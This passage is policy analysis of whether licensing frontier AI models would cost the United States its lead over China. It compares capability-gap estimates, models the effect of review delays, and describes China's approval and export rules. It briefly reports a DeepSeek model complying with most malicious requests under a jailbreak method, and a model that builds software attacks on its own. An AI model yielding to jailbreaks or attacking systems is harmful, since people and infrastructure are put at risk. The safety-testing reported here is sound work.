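The best argument that an American lead could last is based on computing power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. A developer with more computing power can run more experiments, find better algorithms sooner, and use its best models to help build the next ones. Anthropic thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened its controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it would gain from both measures.

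Abiri replies that the United States already had about ten times China's computing power, and $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion, yet the gap between their models nearly closed anyway. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. During 2024 the gap fell from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points on a standard test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a mathematics test. Abiri attributes this to the spread of AI knowledge through published research, open-weight models, security breaches and researchers who change jobs, and to falling costs, which let a follower match the leader with fewer chips.

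Those figures exaggerate the convergence somewhat. Two models that both answer nearly every question correctly will have similar scores, even if they differ widely on harder work. The narrowing on Chatbot Arena has also stopped. Abiri's figures come from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, and the 2026 edition put the gap at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026).

The research group Epoch AI has a longer record in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, every model that took first place on the index was American. Chinese models matched their scores an average of seven months later, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Individual models lose their lead quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, and no model since has led for as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

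Any single advance spreads within months, but the United States has stayed ahead by producing the next one. Abiri's evidence is good against the idea of a permanent advantage. But opponents of licensing need only the more modest claim that America can stay several months ahead as long as it keeps making advances, and the evidence against that is weaker.

### The gap in 2026

Estimates of the gap depend on which models testers compare and which tests they use. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Britain's AI Security Institute compared leading Chinese open-weight models with closed American ones, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Tom's Hardware's *China's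 open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla used the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate how far behind open-weight models in general are. For each new open-weight model, the engineer Sebastian Raschka looked up when a closed model had first reached the same level. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises his results.

| Who measured | When | What they compared | Lag |
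|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Chinese open-weight and American closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro at release and Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |

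The shorter estimates may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, which developers cannot study in advance. DeepSeek described V4 Pro as roughly level with GPT-5.4, whereas CAISI placed it nearer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result, and it reported a widening gap when the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis showed a steady one. A gap of four to eight months is a fair summary of the 2026 estimates.

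The gap between American and Chinese models also changes quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November the top American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the top Chinese one scored 47, though part of the widening came from a change in the index's method. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives two reasons why the lag might grow to nine months. Washington has made it harder for Chinese developers to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and American companies have improved their defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. If the lag keeps growing, it will support Anthropic's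 view that policy can lengthen a lead, though nine months is still short of the 12 to 24 that Anthropic had in mind.

Opponents of regulation cite China's closeness to the United States in AI as a reason not to regulate. NDTV reports that when Kimi K3 appeared, the White House adviser David Sacks said it showed that the United States could not risk slowing down with excessive rules. If the lead is worth defending, a close rival makes each month matter more. But if rivals catch up whatever the United States does, the case that speed can preserve a lead is weaker.

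### What Abiri's evidence says about the cost of rules

The second premise, which Abiri confusingly calls the "low drag" assumption, is that regulation creates a lot of drag. Support for it is easy to find in other industries. Abiri himself reports that the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and that many small banks dropped mortgage products and credit lines. He replies, drawing on studies from several fields, that well-designed rules can speed up innovation.

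The first example comes from finance, where Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs a "sandbox" in which firms try out new products under supervision. The sandbox cut the time firms needed to get authorisation by 40 percent compared with the regulator's ordinary process, and firms that entered raised 15 percent more funding. But the time saving shows that a good approval process is faster than a poor one, whereas American AI developers would be moving from no statutory approval to some. The funding result is more relevant, since a firm can raise more money when investors trust the regulator's judgement. However, it measures the finances of start-ups and is little evidence of how fast the largest AI companies would work.

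Drug approval raises the same difficulty. After Congress gave the FDA new money and deadlines in 1992, its median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 in the most recent period, while approvals rose. This is a strong argument for funding regulators properly and setting them deadlines. But 9.9 months is still longer than almost every recent estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models, so an AI licence that took as long as drug review does now would confirm Johnson's fear.

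Abiri gives most weight to environmental law. The Porter hypothesis holds that strict but flexible environmental standards push firms into innovations that repay the cost of compliance. Abiri cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies as confirmation that such rules consistently drive innovation, and credits California's electric-car mandate with helping to create Tesla. He also cites a more cautious review, which by his own account found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. Small effects rebut the claim that regulation is ruinous, but they don't show that it pays for itself. The car mandate also guaranteed buyers for a new product, which a safety licence does not.

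Some of Abiri's other evidence has little to do with licensing. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut its data-clearance time by about 60 percent, but this was a company improving its own procedures. Abiri introduces a survey as early evidence from AI regulation, but it asked institutional investors about digital assets, a term that usually means cryptocurrencies. He has better support from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. If Bradford is right, Europe's record is poor evidence that "European-style regulations" would cause the United States to lose its lead.

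Together these studies refute the claim that regulation always slows an industry down. None of them measures the effect of licensing frontier models, so they do not rule out that it would slow AI development.

### Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander estimates the cost of AI safety laws in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He considers laws that California and New York had passed or were then considering, which make large developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for catastrophic abilities. He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run such tests, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year, and he allows $25 million for a company to do the same work. Training a next-generation model may cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most about 0.1%.

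People who work at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1 percent of training costs. He adds another 1 percent for rules that safety campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits. If the United States has ten times China's computing power, a 2 percent increase in costs reduces its effective advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

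Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows by the same amount each time the advantage doubles, a fall from tenfold to 9.8-fold shortens it by about three to six days. Alexander compares this with the sale of advanced American chips to China, which he says could cut the advantage to about twofold. By the same calculation, that would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months. He thinks it odd that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules have favoured such sales.

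The comparison is useful, but the estimate has two weaknesses when applied to licensing. It covers duties to disclose and test, but not a wait for an official's permission. If a licence held up development by 30 days, it would set development back five to nine times as much as the rules in the estimate. Alexander also assumes a lead of one to two years, well above the four to eight months that testers measured in 2026, so a given delay would use up a larger share of the lead than his figures imply.

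Alexander admits that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that several such burdens together might change the outcome of a close race. He also argues that safety rules could help the United States stay ahead. California's law makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and better protection makes those models harder for Chinese spies to steal.

### A review of 14, 30 or 90 days

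The effect of a delay is easier to estimate from the speed of progress. Epoch AI, using data from September 2026, found that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, each day of review is equivalent to about 0.04 points of progress.

Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3 on the index, about 5.2 points behind the best American model at the time, Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. An American model had first passed Kimi K3's level 133 days earlier, on 5 March.

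| Length of review | Progress in that time | Share of the 5.2-point lead | Share of the average seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.5 points | 10% | 7% |
| 30 days | 1.2 points | 22% | 14% |
| 90 days | 3.5 points | 67% | 42% |

These shares assume the worst case for licensing, in which Chinese developers lose no time and the American lead shrinks by the full length of the review. Even then, it would take a review of about four and a half months to erase the lead as of July 2026. A review lasting 9.9 months, the FDA's median, would lose 11.6 points, more than twice the lead.

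The estimate is rough. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for Kimi K3 alone runs from 154.7 to 159.7, so the 1.2 points lost in a 30-day review are smaller than the uncertainty about one model's score. A lead of a few index points also has no fixed military or economic value. Still, the calculation suggests that the effect of licensing depends on the length of the review, which the slogan about losing to China leaves out. A two-week review would use up a small part of the lead, while a three-month review could use up most of it.

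### Delaying release and delaying development

The calculation assumes that a late release delays all progress by the same amount, which is usually wrong. The public gets each model 30 days late, but while officials test it, the developer can use it in research and train the next one. A permit to begin training is different, because training cannot start until the permit arrives.

Suppose a developer produces a new model every three months, and officials review each one for 30 days while the developer works on the next. Every release is a month late, but the shortfall stays at 1.2 points no matter how many models follow. Now suppose the review still takes 30 days, but the developer may not start a new model until officials have approved the last one. Each cycle takes four months instead of three, and progress slows from 14 points a year to 10.5. The shortfall grows by 3.5 points a year, so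 a lead of 5.2 points disappears in about 18 months if the rival keeps improving by 14 points a year.

A delay to release alone can still matter, most directly because developers lose revenue that pays for chips and research. Tom's Hardware reports that closed models took 96 percent of the money spent on models through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, between May and September 2025. Their developers can charge more only while their models are better than cheaper alternatives. If a model has two months before competitors overtake it, a month's wait could take up half of its best selling period. When the same rule applies to every American developer, they lose little to one another, but Chinese models and older products remain on sale during the wait.

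Customers may also leave for good, especially if they can't predict when a model will be available. After the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model within days and advertised access without borders. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign governments and businesses learned from the episode that relying on American AI is risky. The sudden order had a different purpose from a scheduled safety review, but a company abroad that needs a dependable supplier may not care why a model is unavailable.

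Frequent releases are another difficulty. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The first two were 28 days apart, so a 30-day review of the first would still have been running when the second was ready. A 90-day review of GPT-5.3 Codex would have ended in May, when OpenAI already had two newer models. If one small team had to test the models one after another, a queue would form and each release would wait longer than the last.

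Faster progress makes a licensing delay matter more, but not in every respect. If both countries advance twice as fast and China stays the same number of months behind, a 30-day review gives up twice as many points but the same share of the lead. That share grows only if the lead shrinks in months, not just in points. The bigger danger for a licensing country is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. A licence that covered a company's internal use of a new model would then delay development itself. A licence that exempted internal use would harm the country's competitive position less, but it would not cover anything the model did inside the company before release.

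### Whether China would lose time too

American law doesn't bind Moonshot or DeepSeek, and Chinese developers appear to put less effort into safety. Anthropic points out that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation as of 2025. In CAISI's tests, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8 percent for American models. Sacks complained in January 2025 that the Biden administration had burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

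The usual objection to this argument is that China already regulates AI and reviews public services before launch. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 models that had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. They call it a fallacy that domestic regulation creates drag, but concede that heavy-handed rules can harm a fast-moving industry. Abiri adds that officials held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months. In the same article, he also says that most leading Chinese models cleared review within weeks, as evidence that oversight need not stop deployment. These claims may both be true if early reviews were slow and later ones quick, but then the quick reviews are also evidence that the process no longer holds Chinese developers back very much.

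China's rules therefore disprove the claim that it is an unrestrained rival, but they don't show that it would match an American safety licence, because much of the Chinese review concerns political content. Graylin and Rosenwasser offer a different reason to doubt that Beijing puts speed above everything else. After Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Chinese officials discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, although it was better than the domestic alternatives. The government seems willing to give up speed for self-sufficiency, though it could equally be preparing for a longer contest in which American suppliers might cut it off.

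The premise is also weak because Chinese progress depends partly on American releases. A company cannot distil a model before it has access to it. The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models, though several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their gains. A new release can also help a rival that copies nothing. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, whose release showed competitors that reasoning models worked.

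GPT-5.4 Pro, the first American model above the level of Moonshot's Kimi K3, came out 133 days before it. A 30-day review would have delayed GPT-5.4 Pro's release to 4 April 2026. If Moonshot's schedule did not depend on American releases, the gap would have shrunk to 103 days. If Moonshot needed the released model to catch up, Kimi K3 would also have slipped by 30 days, leaving the gap at 133. If half of the delay had passed through to Moonshot, the gap would have been 118 days. Nobody has measured the true share, but if it is above zero, the table of reviews overstates how much a release licence would shrink the American lead.

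This applies only to released models. A follower can keep improving its own algorithms and chips while it waits, and a licence that slowed American research would give the follower more time to do so.

### What being first is worth

Some officials think speed is worth serious risks. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the use of AI in a range of military systems, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Imperfect alignment" refers to the chance that AI systems pursue goals their users did not intend.

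Anthropic gives an example of what a country gains by being first. Its Claude Mythos Preview model can find software weaknesses and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had prepared. Instead, the makers of Firefox used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. In June 2026, 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious weaknesses, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI.

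Being first clearly helped here, but the security benefit also depended on holding back general release. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners so that they could repair their software before the public had access. A licence that required the same staged access would have preserved this benefit. An opponent of licensing could reply that Anthropic did this voluntarily and that an official might have blocked the partners' access too. That risk is a reason to exempt defensive work from the waiting period.

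Abiri objects that the advantage is brief, while the risks last. He argues that adversaries have similar tools within months of an American advance, and that careless release has added to the danger from cyberattacks and disinformation. He expects biological weapons to become a greater risk in the medium term, and AI that nobody can control in the long term. There is evidence that dangerous abilities do spread. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in its collection *Open-weight models* that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

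That finding supports both sides. It confirms that a lead in hacking ability is short-lived, but GLM 5.3 came from a company that no American licence would have covered. If such models are coming anyway, defenders want the strongest tools as early as possible. Abiri would answer that unlicensed American frontier development makes dangerous models arrive sooner, because rivals learn from it. He concedes that a temporary lead might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits, such as secure infrastructure or breakthroughs in defence. Whether a lead would justify it is the least settled part of the dispute, because the answer depends on the likelihood of a catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

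The benefits of speed can also be separated from the risks of public release, because armed forces and security agencies can use a model before it goes on general sale. A 30-day delay for the public therefore doesn't have to delay them. The argument that licensing means losing to China is stronger against a training licence, which would keep the model from armed forces and security agencies as well as the public.

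Anthropic, by contrast, thinks a close race with China would press companies to skip safety measures and make governments reluctant to require them, which is one of its reasons for wanting a large lead. On that view, chip controls and safety rules support each other, because a country that is a year ahead can accept a 30-day review more easily than one that is four months ahead.

### Objecting to any licence and objecting to a slow one

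The calculations are a clear reason to oppose a ten-month review, or any system that makes developers stop work between models. They are a much weaker reason to oppose a two-week or 30-day review of finished models, so anyone who rejects even that on competitive grounds needs a further argument.

A small advantage could be decisive, for example under rapid recursive self-improvement. A short review might also become longer. Regulators have reason to ask for more time because they will be blamed for approving a dangerous model, while few people will notice the harm from delaying one. The time limit for American drug reviews tripled in 1962. But FDA review times later fell when Congress supplied money and deadlines, which shows that the trend can be reversed.

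A more basic objection is that the government could refuse a license. A company that can plan around a 30-day wait still cannot plan around an official who may say no for political reasons, and investors may demand higher returns for that risk even if no refusal ever comes. This objection would be serious even without China, but rivalry strengthens it because a wrong refusal could keep the country's best model off the market while a foreign one took its customers.

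Slow or badly run licensing is a separate complaint, and a legislature can address its causes, such as too few testers, unclear standards or rules that fall on the wrong companies. Colorado's 2024 AI law requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. Alexander thinks this law could harm American competitiveness more than safety rules for a few giant developers would, because it discourages thousands of small organisations from using AI at all, and he expects China to compete hardest in putting AI to use.

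The politicians who warn about China seldom say which of these objections they are making. Cruz was attacking European-style rules, Vance was attacking a pause, and Johnson was attacking a moratorium or a hurried law. At the recent rate of progress, a one-year pause would mean losing 14 points, and a 30-day review 1.2 points. Johnson suggested that companies slow down by themselves, but a voluntary delay would take as much time as a compulsory one of the same length. He could reply that a company can speed up again as soon as a rival gets close, whereas a law takes longer to change. He would then be accepting that some delay is tolerable, and the disagreement would be about who should control it.

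## How China approves models before release

China offers a partial test of the claim that licensing means losing the AI race, because since 2023 its internet regulator has decided which chatbots the public may use. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the main rule with six other agencies. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023 and is available in English from AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

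### What a developer has to do

The measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, through an app or through an interface that other companies build on. A service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" needs a security assessment and a filing. In practice regulators apply that phrase to all the usual chatbots and image generators, according to Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous study that draws on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. The process usually runs like this:

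1. The developer screens its training data. The data must come from lawful sources, and personal information generally needs the person's consent.
2. It puts thousands of test questions to the model and checks the answers.
3. It registers its algorithm with the CAC, which is mostly a formality.
4. It applies for a second registration, which exists only for generative models. The application includes a report on its own security assessment, the user agreement, the rules its staff followed when labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions.
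5. It opens accounts for provincial officials, who try out the model. If they don't like the results, the developer adjusts the model and they try again, sometimes over several rounds.
6. The provincial office sends the file to the central CAC for final approval, as Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom* describes. The CAC then adds the product to a public list.

The lawyers contradicted each other on some details, such as whether provincial offices run tests themselves or only forward documents. One company's experience could differ from another's three months later.

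The test questions cover subjects that the state considers sensitive, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. A model must give the "correct" answer to at least 90 percent of them, according to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, adds that the training data goes through a similar screening. A technical standard, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, sets requirements for the data, the model and the developer's safety measures.

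Supervision continues after launch. A developer that finds illegal content must stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data and the algorithm and, in serious cases, suspend a service. The CAC also runs campaigns against products that skipped registration. By June 2025, websites and AI platforms directed by Shanghai's internet office had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents that broke the rules, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*.

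### A filing that works as a licence

The 2023 measures formally require an assessment and a filing, not a licence. Developers need a permit only where another law requires one. China's 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms used the same kind of filing, which a company could complete up to ten working days after its service started.

Experts disagree about whether the system amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes the scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports lawyers' observation that many firms now need no licence and only register their security assessments with a local office. Sheehan wrote in an earlier work that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Both may be right, since Zhang's description fits the easy algorithm registration and Sheehan's fits the second registration. A public chatbot needs both registrations,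 so the system is de facto licensing because the developer cannot launch without official consent.

Unusually, no developer formally fails. A developer whose model does badly changes it and tries again, and some may repeat this for a long time. The government publishes only the successes, which had reached 190 by August 2024. A Chinese news outlet, 36kr, counted 305 models that May and estimated that about 45 percent had registered. Sixty of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to launch a model. If none of those had registered, about 56 percent of the remaining models had. The developers of the others may have been waiting, given up or never applied, so the figures don't measure how strict the regulator was.

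American opponents of licensing see this history as a warning. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that a light registration requirement grew into a state veto over what AI products may output, and that an American review could grow in the same way. The Chinese requirement did expand like this, without a new statute. But Chinese officials already had broad control over online speech when they began reviewing chatbots, and a court could not easily have stopped them. An American agency would start with less power and face more lawsuits.

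China's approval system was originally meant to control information. Sheehan describes its main goal as preventing public models from producing content that breaks censorship rules, and every insider who spoke to Bit Wise expected the official tests to focus mainly on content. The system therefore doesn't fit safety licensing or security licensing very well, because a model can answer 90 percent of political questions acceptably without anyone learning whether it could plan a cyberattack.

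### Slower launches and a narrower gap

Registration slowed companies down at first. Sheehan reports that some waited several months for clearance, which fits the six months that officials held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot. Others gave up on generative AI after seeing the requirements and turned to industrial uses of AI. China's best models were already far behind American ones in mid-2023. The gap later narrowed, though it had seemed likely to grow, and in early 2025 the success of DeepSeek's V3 model cut hundreds of billions of dollars from the value of American technology shares.

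This disproves the claim that a country must fall behind if it makes developers wait for approval. It doesn't show that the waiting was harmless, because nobody can observe how China would have done without the measures. Without registration, the average lag might have been five months instead of seven, or it might have been the same. Comparing only the best models also leaves out the companies that gave up, one of which could have become another DeepSeek.

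Another reason the gap is a poor gauge of the damage is that it compares the best models' capabilities, whereas registration mainly delays services for Chinese consumers. The measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer can therefore train its next model while officials test the last one. Bit Wise also suggested that some companies might focus on business customers, for whom the hurdles are lower, or launch abroad while they waited. Any harm would mostly be lost sales and products that were never released, and Sheehan gives no figures for either.

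China can also protect a delayed developer from foreign competition. If a foreign service doesn't meet the measures, the CAC can have other agencies take technical action against it. A Chinese company waiting for clearance is therefore less likely to lose its home customers to an American chatbot. An American company waiting for a licence would lack that protection unless the licensing requirement also applied to foreign models.

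Sheehan doesn't think regulation caused the catch-up. He believes policy matters far less than researchers, money and computing power. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and large companies such as Alibaba have the engineers and equipment to build at scale. American companies have much more capital and computing power, which he thinks helped them regain some of their advantage over the past year. These factors could hide a moderate harm or benefit from registration.

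Sheehan also gives some credit to the way China regulates, which officials call "small, fast, flexible". They issue narrow rules quickly, reuse the tools of earlier rules, and leave details to technical standards that companies help write. When regulators first met companies about their algorithms in 2022, they had only a crude understanding of the technology. They learned more through years of tests and meetings, and Sheehan thinks this has made enforcement much more streamlined and reasonable.

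The rate of approvals fits his account. The CAC cleared 190 models in roughly the first year, or about 16 a month. By the end of 2025 the total had passed 700, an average of about 32 a month since August 2024. Faster processing could explain the increase, but so could more applicants.

Even if China now clears models quickly, a safety regulator might not. The CAC already has a list of questions, a pass mark and a long-standing view of which answers it wants, while a safety regulator would still have to write such a list. China's experience is therefore better evidence that developers can tolerate an approval step than that a safety regulator could decide quickly.

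### How rivalry shapes the Chinese rules

The CAC's April 2023 draft rules for generative AI were stricter than the final version, issued three months later. AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* required developers to submit a security assessment to the CAC before offering any generative AI product to the public. The final version limits this duty to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and no longer specifies that the assessment must precede release. It also provides for "tolerant and cautious" supervision and encourages work on algorithms, chips and data.

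The exemption for research and internal use matters more to the race with the United States than any of these changes. Because of this exemption, the Chinese rule can delay releases but mostly does not restrict development.

Regulators then went beyond the text of the rules by interpreting the category of services broadly and adding the second registration, even though China was still far behind. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and reduce costs for companies. Competition may have been one motive. Another, a lawyer told Bit Wise, was that the CAC was struggling to keep up with the number of filings.

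*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie paper, describes the balance between control and growth as shifting in cycles since 2017 as China's view of its own technological and economic position changes. On this account, officials loosen control when they think the country is behind and tighten it when they feel more secure. The softer final measures of 2023 fit this pattern, as do the additional rules that followed DeepSeek's success. The second registration fits less well because regulators introduced it when Chinese models were weak.

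Fear of a rival's strength can also lead to tighter control. In September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security in all areas.

The Carnegie Endowment (2023) expected China to release a general AI law in the following years, comparable in scale to the European Union's AI Act. More than three years later, China still has none. The government's 2026 legislative plan schedules draft laws on space and broadcasting for submission to the legislature, but for AI it includes only a promise to speed up comprehensive legislation, according to Mondaq's *2026년 입법 업무 계획 발표*.

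China is still pursuing the idea, however. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a basic and comprehensive AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang gave no date in the remarks Caixin quotes.

Rivalry is a plausible reason for the delay, though the evidence is indirect. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* argues that specific rules should come first because AI's uses and risks vary widely between industries, and that lawmakers should focus for now on removing barriers to AI development. This is an argument for growth, and it doesn't depend on competition with the United States.

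### Frontier risks

China's newer rules go beyond censorship, and a few deal with the dangers that safety licensing is meant to address.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Assessment, filing and, in effect, CAC consent before a public launch |
| Labelling rules | In force since September 2025 | Visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content |
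| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force since January 2026 | Existing security duties, with fines of up to 10 million yuan |
| Policy on AI agents | Issued in May 2026 | Ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Published in September 2026 | Attention to the risks of agents and open-source models |
| Export registration | In force since 16 October 2026 | Registration before certain transfers of AI technology abroad |
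| Export licences for frontier models | Proposed | A licence before such transfers |

China's policy on agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. It would be the world's first, according to Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI, who is quoted in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

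The Safety Governance Framework is a guidance document. Its second version, in 2025, covered catastrophic risks and open-source models in more detail than the first, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the third version extends to agents. None of these measures is a safety licence for frontier models, since a developer can train a model without an official first agreeing that it lacks dangerous capabilities.

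### Open weights and the export rules

The 2023 measures regulate services, and a company that publishes a model's weights is not obviously providing one. Beijing could still have stopped such releases, by legal means or otherwise. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable, since DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 were released.

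Competition helps to explain why the Chinese government allows open models. They have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, and they undercut American companies on price. They also suit developers that lack the chips to serve large numbers of users themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the government's mind, since it already monitors and censors the platforms they would need to reach people. A growing risk of cyberattacks on Chinese targets might change it.

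By July 2026 officials were discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai how to limit foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Concern about American models such as Mythos had made officials more eager to protect Chinese ones. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence.

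A frontier model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out:

- Training used at least 10²⁶ floating point operations. The largest Chinese training runs have used about a fifth of that.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations, on measures that include performance, safety, training efficiency and how much people use it.

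The parameter limit allows the rule to cover developers that are short of chips. Many of them build very large models that use only a small part of their parameters for any given task, so a limit based on computation alone would not cover these models. The top-ten condition is much vaguer, because rankings differ and a model might qualify on a single narrow measure.

The proposed licence would cover transfers of weights, source code and similar know-how. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and online interfaces, so the proposal would do more to protect ownership of the technology than to restrict its use. However, deploying a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

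The government promises "automatic" licences for open-source releases. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, expects these to be used mainly for monitoring, but notes that no procedure for them exists yet. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days, and a similar wait for open-source models would be about as long as the 14-day review considered earlier. Colville is more concerned that officials could later use the same step to delay or block a release.

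The ministry cites safety as its reason and mentions the risk of attacks on infrastructure and government systems. Chinese experts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, also mention keeping core technologies in the country now that China exports technology as well as importing it. This is close to security licensing, and it supports the Carnegie view that control grows with China's confidence.

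The licences were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Registration before export is already compulsory, but the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal stresses in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that it is not a licence. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

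Developers may already be adjusting to the proposal. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba released its newest flagship without publishing the weights. The timing suggests that the proposal had an effect, but Alibaba can also earn more from a model that customers cannot download. But the draft controls would not cover technology that is already public, so a company with a large model nearly ready also has a reason to publish it before the rule becomes final.

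## Why AI companies ask for licences and why they fight them

American companies' positions on licensing are as hard for outsiders to interpret as Alibaba's decision to keep its newest model's weights private. OpenAI asked for a licensing agency in 2023, preferred voluntary rules in 2025 and supported slower development in 2026.

### Parity, exclusion and delay

A company may want parity, meaning a rule that makes its rivals take the same precautions so that it doesn't fall behind by being safe. In the worked example with two developers, both do better under an effective rule than without one, so each has an honest reason to ask for it.

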